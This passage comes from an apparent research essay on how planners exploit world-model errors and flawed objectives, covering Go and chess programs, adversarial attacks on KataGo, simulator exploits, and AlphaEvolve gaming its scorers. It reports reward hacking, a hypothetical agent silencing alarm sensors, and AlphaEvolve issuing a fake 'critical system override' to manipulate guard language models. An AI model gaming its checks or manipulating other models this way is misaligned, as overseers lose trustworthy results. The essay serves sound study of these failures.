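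It is less clear whether planners also switch to exploiting other errors. A planner that can no longer exploit one wrong prediction will choose whichever plan now ranks highest, and that plan may depend on another wrong prediction. The results of the second round of retraining with LeWorldModel are consistent with this, but also with failures unrelated to exploitation. Crosby and colleagues describe two causes of ruined trials, a monitor that intervenes when nothing is wrong and a planner that exploits the world model, but they don't count how many of the 102 ruined trials each one caused. To find out whether planners switch errors, researchers would need to list the errors that the chosen plans depend on before and after each improvement.

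None of these experiments measured whether planners stop exploiting model errors and start finding unintended plans that work. The defences would do little to stop such plans. Randomness in the model mostly removes fragile plans, and recalibrating a sensor is not fragile. Retraining could even make the problem worse by making the agent more certain that the plan works. If the water plant's agent recalibrates the sensor and the alarms stop, the new data confirm the model's prediction. An annotator who judges only realism, as in *RENEW*, would also have to approve the prediction.

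The tasks were also unlikely to reveal this kind of failure. A model of a tabletop contains no sensors to disable or people to deceive. In the Doom experiment, the score measured survival, which was also what the researchers wanted. In the kitchen tasks, a trial failed only if the robot ran out of time, so a robot could knock over a bowl while completing the task and the trial could still count as a success.

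An experiment on this question would need to measure each chosen plan's predicted score, its actual score and, separately, how well it achieves what the designers want. At the water plant, these measures would be predicted alarms, recorded alarms and hours of unsafe water. If a plan had zero predicted alarms and ten unsafe hours, it would be model exploitation if ten alarms were recorded and reward hacking if none were. Researchers could then improve the world model in stages, keeping the planner and objective unchanged, and see whether reward hacking replaces model exploitation. The robot experiments by Zholus and colleagues came close to this design, but they measured only task success.

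## Game-playing programs that found strategies people had not

When a robot's planner produces a surprising plan, the cause may be an error in its learned world model or a flaw in its objective. Chess and Go mostly rule out both causes, because their rules determine exactly which position follows from each move, and winning is the whole objective. If a program wins with a move that no strong player would have considered, the move worked and did what the designers wanted.

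A Go program that knows the rules can predict exactly what position a move will produce, but it can still be wrong about who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ games. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of these and has to estimate the rest.

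### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, used two kinds of neural network to narrow its search. A *policy network* proposed moves. It learned to predict experts' next moves from 30 million positions in human games, and was right 57% of the time on new positions. A *value network* estimated who would win from a given position.

To train the value network, DeepMind first had a copy of the policy network improve by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. This stronger copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each. Training on every position from complete human games had worked badly because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge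 positions.

A tree search combined the networks. AlphaGo's version of the selection rule described earlier gives extra weight to moves that the policy network considers likely. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P / (1 + N).

As before, Q is the move's average evaluation and N is the number of times the search has tried it. P is the policy network's probability for the move. The factor k grows with the number of simulations that have passed through the position. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

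P affects which moves the search tries first, but the evaluations determine which move it finally chooses. Suppose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, untried moves start at 0, and k is five times the square root of the number of simulations. The policy network gives a familiar move a probability of 40% and a strange move 0.01%, and the other moves are clearly bad. The familiar move leads to even positions, with an average evaluation of 0. The search first tries the strange move after about 4,000 simulations. If the positions it leads to average 0.1, the search then uses nearly all its simulations on that move, and after about 8,000 simulations in total the program chooses it. With only 1,000 simulations, the program would never have tried it.

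AlphaGo's search played better with a policy network trained to imitate people than with a stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trains the network to favor a single best move. A planner can therefore do better with individually weaker but more varied proposals.

### Move 37 and the programs that followed

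In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) recounts that move 37 of the second game astonished the commentators, almost all of whom thought no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. AlphaGo's engineers found that its network trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The program's search chose the move because of the positions it led to.

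A low probability shows that a move is unusual, not that it is good. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. It was a strong move that AlphaGo was not ready for. The program had been ahead until then, but it responded badly and lost.

Later programs give stronger evidence that human players had missed a great deal. A version called AlphaGo Master beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Master lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess.

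In this method, a single network both proposes moves and estimates who will win. The program plays against itself, using tree search to improve on the network's proposals. Training then adjusts the network to propose the moves that the search ranked highest and to predict who won. The network can then immediately propose a move that once took thousands of simulations to find, and the next search starts from that proposal.

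AlphaZero learned much that chess players already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. But AlphaZero also played differently from people. It often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board, a habit people noticed by studying its games (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). It also put less weight on the number and value of its pieces than human players do.

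*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which a grandmaster and AlphaZero chose different plans. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero planned to put the bishop on a more aggressive square first, provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

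### Perfect play that experts cannot explain

For chess positions with up to seven pieces, programs have replaced estimates with complete tables, which they build by working backwards from every possible checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The positions left unlabelled at the end are draws. The finished tables give perfect play in these endgames, though chess as a whole remains unsolved.

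With a rook and knight against two knights, the longest forced win takes 262 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands such play no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. Anyone can confirm that the moves work by following them to checkmate, but experts cannot explain what most of them are for.

This is closer to Yudkowsky's example of the unrecognizable air conditioner than move 37 is. Inspecting a plan may therefore not be enough to judge it, even when every step is visible and the rules are simple. The plans in the tables at least come with a proof that they work, which is usually unavailable outside small, closed games.

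### What people learned from the programs

If programs found good strategies that people had missed, people should play better after studying those strategies. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

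Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games. After 2016, players left known sequences earlier, and their new moves were closer in quality to familiar ones. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

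Memorizing the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but probably not all of it. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. KataGo is an imperfect measure here because players were learning from similar programs, so some of the gain could reflect shared preferences. But *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that access to the programs caused real improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

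The programs changed human openings less than many players expected. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mostly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then the rate of change returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, and the experiments of the early 1930s had changed openings much more. These findings are compatible with the improvement that Shin and colleagues measured over the first 60 moves, because players could find better continuations within old families of openings.

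People had also been moving towards the programs' style before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games, it agreed with the players' moves more often in later games. People might therefore have eventually made some of the programs' discoveries themselves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

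Schut and colleagues tried to extract unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero directly. They compared the line of play it preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a pattern v in the network's internal activity that was at least as strong along the preferred line at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are lists of numbers that describe the network's activity at step t in the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. Many patterns can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks a simple one, with few numbers far from zero.

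Most of the patterns were useless or already familiar. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each pattern and checked whether that version improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining patterns because human games could explain them about as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

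Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Across the 13 ideas tested, the average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

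The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves, but they can't rule it out. If the gain is real, world champions can learn to find at least some of the plans they miss, unlike the long wins in the endgame tables. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

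### Games with hidden information

In some games, players know the rules but can't see the whole position. A planner has to allow for many possible positions at once and avoid revealing too much about its own position. Programs have recently become superhuman at several of these games.

In Stratego, a board wargame, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that combines self-play with search during the game. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Obscuro relies entirely on search during play and evaluates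 positions with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program.

Superhuman play doesn't always require a tree search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for an online strategy game by self-play alone, using four graphics processors for a week. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores don't show that it found new strategies, since a program can also win by playing familiar ones more accurately than people do.

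### Strategies that the strongest programs missed

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, had not found every strategy a person could use against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play plans against an opponent that plays as it does.

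The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for much of its territory because a few of the adversary's stones were still there. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting. The win was valid under the rules KataGo had trained on, but it shows that even in Go, the formal objective can differ from what players usually mean by winning.

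Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically predicted a better than 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. More search made KataGo less vulnerable to this attack but did not eliminate the weakness.

| Simulations by KataGo per move | Games won by the adversary |
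|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive home computers.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

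KataGo lost because of a prediction error. It had an exact model of the rules, but it misjudged the ring, so bad moves looked good. The adversary's plan worked because it was based on how KataGo would reply. With a model of the board alone, the plan would have looked terrible, since a competent opponent would save the ring. Adding KataGo to the model made this the best plan available, which is consistent with the general argument.

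Defences have only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three of them:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a KataGo that usually beat the earlier attackers. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of games when this KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it ran 4,096.
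- A Go program built on a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people can easily defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. A planner's overall strength is therefore poor evidence that it has found any particular plan, whether useful or harmful.

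### What board games leave out

These programs could compute every legal move and its immediate result from the start. They improved by predicting distant consequences better and by searching more, not by learning about a larger part of the world. Games therefore show that better predictions can uncover good plans among familiar actions, even ones people have studied for centuries. The results leave open what happens when a model grows to include sensors, money or people.

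Moves on a board also affect nothing outside the game, so the worst an unforeseen plan can do is make someone lose a game. A Go program can't bribe its opponent or access the file that stores the position, though a language model playing chess on a computer may be able to edit that file.

In chess, the objective of winning leaves out nothing that people care about. AlphaZero sacrifices its queen whenever it predicts that doing so will help it win, and this does no harm because a queen has no value apart from winning. A planner running a hospital might similarly give up the backup generator to meet a budget target, even though patients could need it in a power cut.

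## Simulators and automatic scorers whose flaws were found by search

Chess and Go have short rules that people know completely. A physics simulator also has exact rules, but they take up thousands of lines of code, and its programmers rarely know everything the code permits. An unwanted trick that relies on a quirk of the code is reward hacking if the goal is to do well in the simulated world itself, and model exploitation if the simulator stands in for reality.

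More accurate physics would remove such a trick, but it wouldn't fix a bad reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of each problem from researchers who trained agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Some agents earned reward for damaging enemy units whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy. Shields do grow back in StarCraft II, so the fault lay in the reward. Other agents moved their units outside the area where they could control them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers fixed that by changing how the software handled the boundary.

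### Hide-and-seek

At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). The hiders received 1 point at each time step if no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

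| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter |

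Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage, but seekers then learned to surf on boxes. A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box and grabbed hold of it. The simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, even when it was off the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. A real robot on top of a box couldn't travel this way, because it would have only the box to push against.

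The hiders also found a physics error. They could force a ramp through the wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. In an earlier version, the playground had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for the whole game. The researchers then added outer walls and a penalty for straying too far.

Training produced both the shelters and the surfing by strengthening whatever had raised a team's score. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of six stages of growing skill, while Dharna and colleagues list it among the exploits. Whether it is a skill or an exploit depends on what people wanted from the experiment.

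These agents learned by trial and error, with the simulator showing them the true result of each action, and did not plan with a world model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a long search in a rich domain finds strategies the designers missed, but only indirect evidence about better world models. A planner that could predict the effect of grabbing a box while standing on it might find surfing with far less trial and error.

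How much an agent explores also affects which flaws it finds. Agents trained on small batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps, and agents trained in less varied playgrounds went through fewer stages. Someone who had stopped training after 200 million games would not have seen any surfing and might have concluded that the simulator was sound.

### Older cases from digital evolution

Researchers working with evolutionary algorithms had been telling such stories for decades. These algorithms start with a set of designs, keep the ones that score best, make altered copies of them and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects and fact-checks many of the stories.

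In 2015, a search for varied ways of moving a six-legged robot found that it could travel quickly without its feet touching the ground if it turned upside down. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result from 2024, when Batra and colleagues searched for as many gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid, sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A share of zero for both feet seemed impossible. Simulations of this humanoid normally stop when its torso drops below a set height, but Batra and colleagues had removed that rule. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips. The usual rule would have kept this gait out of the search, and the measure of foot contact did not require the humanoid to stand.

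In 2002 Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search on real hardware. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. To make the task harder, they left out the capacitors engineers normally use to set the rhythm. The score rewarded any output, then the right frequency, then steadiness over two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to pass during the brief test.

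The flaw here was in the score, since no simulator was involved. A simulation of the circuit alone would have left out the radio waves in the room, so the search could not have found the receiver. The physical laboratory gave the search more possible solutions than its designers had in mind, much as a broader world model gives a planner more candidate plans.

### Prior knowledge and new loopholes

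A later case suggests that knowledge can lead a search to loopholes that earlier searches missed. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack, using a language model's judgment of what looked like progress as an extra reward. The agent was credited with success in 40% of games, far more than the researchers expected, but it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters at random. When a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

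Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same software. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that guidance from the language model helped the agent explore deeper and reach rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but the episode was an accident, not a controlled comparison.

Knowledge can also steer an agent away from a flaw, as it seems to have done in a 2022 Minecraft experiment at OpenAI. An agent that had first learned from videos of human play discovered that it could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. It was rewarded for the item but couldn't use it. A version that had learned from only the first few minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools, did not do this. The researchers think it already knew how to craft properly. Real tools lead to rarer materials and more reward later, so crafting properly earned more reward over a whole game than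 the exploit did, and an agent that knew how to craft had a reason to prefer it.

### AlphaEvolve's discoveries

Some recent systems use language models to write programs and automatic scorers to select them. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. A scoring program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each version. The highest-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

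Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for solutions, instead of the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and was scored by the quality of what it found. A single slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that ran millions of quick trials.

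AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. One of these was to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. It also found a solid with a volume of at least 1.81 that fits around two bends in a three-dimensional corridor, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

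Another problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve to look for nearly symmetrical arrangements with most points near the edge, and after a few days it found 112. This result is easy to check. A computer can test all 227,920 sets of three points without rounding, because the squared distances between grid points are whole numbers.

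The ball arrangement needed more care because computers round the coordinates. The scorer added up the overlaps between balls, and AlphaEvolve reduced the total to almost zero. Georgiev and colleagues then relied on a mathematical argument that an arrangement so close to correct can be made exact.

### Scores that were too good

The same procedure also found solutions that exploited flaws in the scorer. AlphaEvolve kept whatever scored well, so whether a high score reflected a better construction or a measurement error depended entirely on the scorer.

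On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function. The scorer estimated areas under curves from sampled points, so its estimates could be wrong when a curve changed sharply between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this flaw and earned an impossible score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, a restriction that worked well on related problems.

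The scorer has the same double role as the simulator. Its score is AlphaEvolve's objective, so producing the irregular function is reward hacking. The scorer is also a mathematician's model of the true area, and the function exploits an error in that model.

In a second case, a small geometrical mistake created a loophole. The problem was to find how few triangles a large network can contain if a given share of its possible links is present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against links. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them.

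A network with half the possible links need not contain any triangles, but one with two thirds must contain at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. A straight line between these two points gives 11.1% halfway along, but the true minimum there is 11.9% because the real curve bulges upwards. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the total area was smaller than the proven minimum.

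Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a bound that no choice of points can push below the true curve. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. Halfway between the two points in the example, this gives a poor estimate of 22.2%. But AlphaEvolve could now improve its score only by proposing better networks, and it converged on the correct curve.

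Other precautions were simpler. When AlphaEvolve searched for infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the scorer required them to meet inside a fixed cube. Without this rule, AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by proposing nearly parallel cylinders that met extremely far away. For another problem, the researchers compared a fast scorer that rounded its numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. A stricter scorer often takes longer to run, so fewer candidates can be tested.

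The triangle error was easy to notice because mathematicians already knew the answer. On an open problem, a result that exploited the scorer could look like a new record. A surprising result can also mean that the researchers were wrong. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve failed to confirm what Georgiev and colleagues believed was the full answer. When they inspected its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions. They then conjectured corrected inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

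### Language models as scorers

A scorer that includes a language model gives the search more to exploit. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model. The model had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that made the model output the formula anyway, and the best programs competed on how quickly they did this. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, which prevented this, though the model still got many answers wrong.

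Their other experiment was a logic puzzle about three doors and three guards, one of whom always lies. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize money over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would logically guarantee the top prize of $110, but they earned only $83 because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then began telling the guards that a system error required them to speak truthfully, and it eventually earned the full $110 by announcing a "critical system override" that suspended their roles.

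The scorer had undervalued a correct solution and then rewarded a manipulative one. The manipulation also depended on AlphaEvolve's language model having learned that false system messages can override another model's instructions. A program that only adjusts numbers could not have written such a message.

Developers have begun to add checks for programs that exploit the scorer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program that passes the scorer and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Vesper does not use suspected exploits as starting points for new programs, because a single program with an inflated score could otherwise dominate the selection and spread its exploit to the programs derived from it.

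A model that checks another model's output can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues report a 2024 system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model.

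Search tools are becoming easier to obtain and need less human direction. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent directs the search as well as writing the candidate programs. Specifying what counts as a good solution can still take people a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

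## Whether language models search for plans or reproduce human ones

AlphaEvolve is clearly a search, because a scoring program outside the language model selects which candidates to keep. When someone asks a language model for a plan, there is no such program, and the model writes one word after another, as it learned to do from text by people. If it writes the plan a person would typically write, more knowledge makes the plan better informed but still familiar. If it instead compares possible plans by their predicted results, more knowledge can lead it to plans that nobody would have written.

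### The two views

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Training does not depend on what would happen if someone acted on the text.

On the *sampling view*, a base model therefore simulates the many kinds of people and characters that appear in its training text. It can continue a saint's speech or a swindler's without sharing the goals of either. Better prediction does not make the characters cleverer. For example, a base model that knows more about chess will imitate a beginner's blunders more accurately.

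Suppose a base model reads the water plant's maintenance log, followed by the heading "Plan for reducing alarms". Engineers rarely write that they will silence the sensor, so the model rarely writes it either, even if it could predict exactly what silencing the sensor would do. The same plan becomes likely if the model is continuing a novel about a corrupt engineer. The preceding text determines which plans are probable, and the model uses its knowledge to work out their details.

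Companies turn base models into assistants by training them further. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training mostly selects and refines one character from the many the model can already simulate. Part of their evidence is that models trained to put security holes into code also expressed a wish to harm people. The code had nothing to do with harming people, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to want to harm them. The effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request is no sign of malice.

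This view also offers an answer to Bensinger's argument at MIRI about a plan drawn at random from everything that could be written. A language model's plans would come from the much smaller set that people might plausibly write. That set still includes harmful plans and plans with odd goals. For example, when Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that assistant training encouraged this goal.

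The *searching view* emphasizes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a language model writes many answers, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An answer's success depends on its result, whether or not a person would have written it. Many models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which lets them try one approach and switch to another if it fails. On this view, enough such training turns a simulator of people into a planner that starts from human proposals but is not limited to them.

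In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that an AI system could do something very impressive only by searching for actions that achieve its goal or by imitating skilled people. Byrnes thinks that today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation and are therefore not ruthless by default, but that imitation alone will never take them far beyond human knowledge.

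Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented science and industry. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up unless the models chose which new ideas to keep based on results. Over the centuries, this selection would replace what the models had learned from people.

One commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also invent things, because people do. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. The commenter also suggested that reward training might produce models that search for plans but keep human-like goals, because they started from imitation.

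The dispute combines two separate issues: how a model arrives at a plan, and how much the plan resembles what people write. A model could search carefully and still choose an ordinary plan.

### What competence implies about knowledge

Both views assume that language models know a great deal about the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its training or design. They define an agent as a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. They require its chance of success on every goal with up to n stages to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

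The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent operates a valve that jams with a probability the researchers don't know. The agent must press a button and then turn the valve 20 times. Pressing A commits it to the goal of at most k jams, and pressing B to the goal of more than k. If the valve jams 30% of the time, a perfect agent presses B when k is 5, because the chance of more than five jams is 58%. When k is 6 it presses A, because the chance of six or fewer is 61%. The researchers can tell from the value of k at which the agent switches buttons that the valve jams roughly 30% of the time, without turning it themselves.

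If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the estimate obtained this way, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the agent is perfect and the true probability P is 0.5, goals with 51 stages are enough to estimate it to within 0.1, and goals with 5,001 stages are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

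Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is in principle enough to work out an effective policy for *any* well-defined objective. An agent that learned about its environment while pursuing harmless goals could therefore have the knowledge it needs for harmful ones. This supports the premise that knowledge alone does not favour good plans.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent knows much about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the theorem guarantees only that even a perfect agent with 101-stage goals reveals that probability to within about 0.0045, an error more than four times the probability. A competent agent may therefore lack the knowledge needed for a plan that depends on two safety systems failing together. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage and being switched off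 for good. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose randomly, provided their failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two goals like those in the valve example always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so its choices need not reveal anything.

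Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It implies that even an agent that sees nothing must know the probabilities of the world it acts in, because the goals refer to the real state and the agent may reach a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not necessarily need this knowledge, so an agent scored on recorded alarms might do its job perfectly while knowing little about the water.

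Neither theorem settles whether language models search. Richens and colleagues point out that their result shows a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without comparing any plans.

### Looking ahead inside a network

If a network compares plans internally, its activity should contain information about future steps, and changing that information should change what it does now.

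*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports both signs in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, when run without its tree search. Interfering with the network's activity on certain squares that mattered only for later moves did unusual damage to its choice of the current move. A simple readout of the activity also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The positions had a single best line of play, so the results are good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line, but not that it compares several.

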